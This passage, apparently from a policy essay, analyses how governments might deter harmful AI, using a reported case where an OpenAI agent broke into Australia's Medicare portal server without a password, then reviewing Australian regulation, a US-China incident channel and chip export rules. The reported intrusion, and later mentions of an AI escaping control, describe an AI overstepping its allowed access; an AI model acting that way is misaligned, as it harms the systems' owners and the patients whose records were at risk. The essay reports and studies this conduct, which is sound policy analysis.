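OpenAI's security team recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10, it emailed a government inbox meant for tips from the public. It reported that the agent had made the server carry out instructions without a password, but that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days later.

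Australian officials first saw the email on September 11, 84 days after the breach, and they learned of the breach only because the company told them. A threat to punish harmful AI conduct would have had little force here, since the victim did not know about the breach. OpenAI had not noticed either, so the American government could hardly have stopped the agent in time.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare portal breach in New York on September 24 and directed his complaints at OpenAI (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He telephoned its chief executive, Sam Altman, who admitted that the company had not done enough. Albanese said it was up to OpenAI to explain why there had been several breaches. In October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response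 to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

Australia gave no public sign of holding the American government responsible. But that week Albanese argued at the United Nations for international limits on AI, and Australia joined more than 20 countries in calling for global standards and human control. Trump attacked calls to slow AI in his own UN speech. As an American ally with a fairly minor complaint, Australia had little reason to start a quarrel, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a rival would do after serious damage.

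The government instead turned to its own law. On November 10 it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned and promised a regulator that could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One recommendation was to consider a new offence for a company that "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent harm its model then causes. The offence would resemble the charge of passive sponsorship, but it would apply to the developer rather than its host state and require only negligence.

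OpenAI will probably escape punishment. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Under the planned rules, companies that report incidents promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties. This is assurance in the sense of the compliance condition, because it makes admitting an incident less risky. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting. They may be sincere, but a duty to report would also restrict them much less than a limit on what they can build.

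Because OpenAI wants to do business in Australia, the Australian government can punish the company without threatening its host, the United States. This gives Australia an advantage over a government trying to coerce the United States itself. The approach would not work against a military project or a company with no Australian customers.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk and to warn each other. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September 2026, their governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

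Bessent said that the United States and China would warn each other of serious incidents and that they expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* noted that neither government had explained what counted as an incident or which agency would run the hotline. In mid-November they still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

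Specialists disagree about where the threshold should be. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

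The channel contains no threat and limits nobody's development of AI, though it could still help with assurance. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, a quick and believable warning might keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. But the warning would also reveal what went wrong and perhaps what the system can do. Pauly found that targets of coercion fear this kind of disclosure because it can lead to new demands, and either government might stay silent for the same reason.

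At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne. Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Neither report describes a way to check the promise about military decisions. The agreement is narrow, as the conditional reading recommends, but both armed forces could probably accept it without giving much up.

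### Chip rules for countries that host data centres

Three days before that meeting, the United States began requiring licences to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies rent computing power. American companies are exempt (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). The rule is the closest thing so far to a harboring doctrine for AI, because it restricts a country's chip imports over what foreigners do with computers on its soil.

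Unlike Bush's threat, the rule restricts the chips directly, so it can reduce Chinese access even if none of the five host governments changes its policy. Washington did not ask them to expel Chinese customers in exchange for being left alone. To coerce them as well, it would have to say what they could do to win easier treatment.

Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of the advanced chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. This fits the backfire reading, although China wanted its own chip industry before the November rule and Bessent thinks it is many years behind. If China no longer needed American chips, it would be harder to pressure.

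### Whether terrorism is the right comparison

A state that sponsors terrorism expects the violence to fall on someone else, but an AI system that escaped control could harm its host as badly as any other country. The host therefore has a reason to be careful even without a threat from abroad. The leading AI hosts are also roughly equal powers, unlike the United States and the Taliban. On this view, the arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow are a much better guide than the harboring doctrine, because each side limited weapons that could have destroyed both.

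This objection has merit, but the host and its rivals share only the danger of accidents. The MAIM proposal also targets projects that succeed, and in that case the host keeps the benefits while its rivals bear the risk. A government may also accept that accidents are a danger but think losing the race is worse, which seems to be Washington's position.

If the United States could not make far weaker governments give up militant groups, a similar threat should work even less well against a state of equal power that is asked to give up something more valuable. The more hopeful lesson, that narrow demands and believable promises can succeed, has less evidence behind it and rests heavily on Libya, where one ruler gave up a programme that had not yet produced a weapon.
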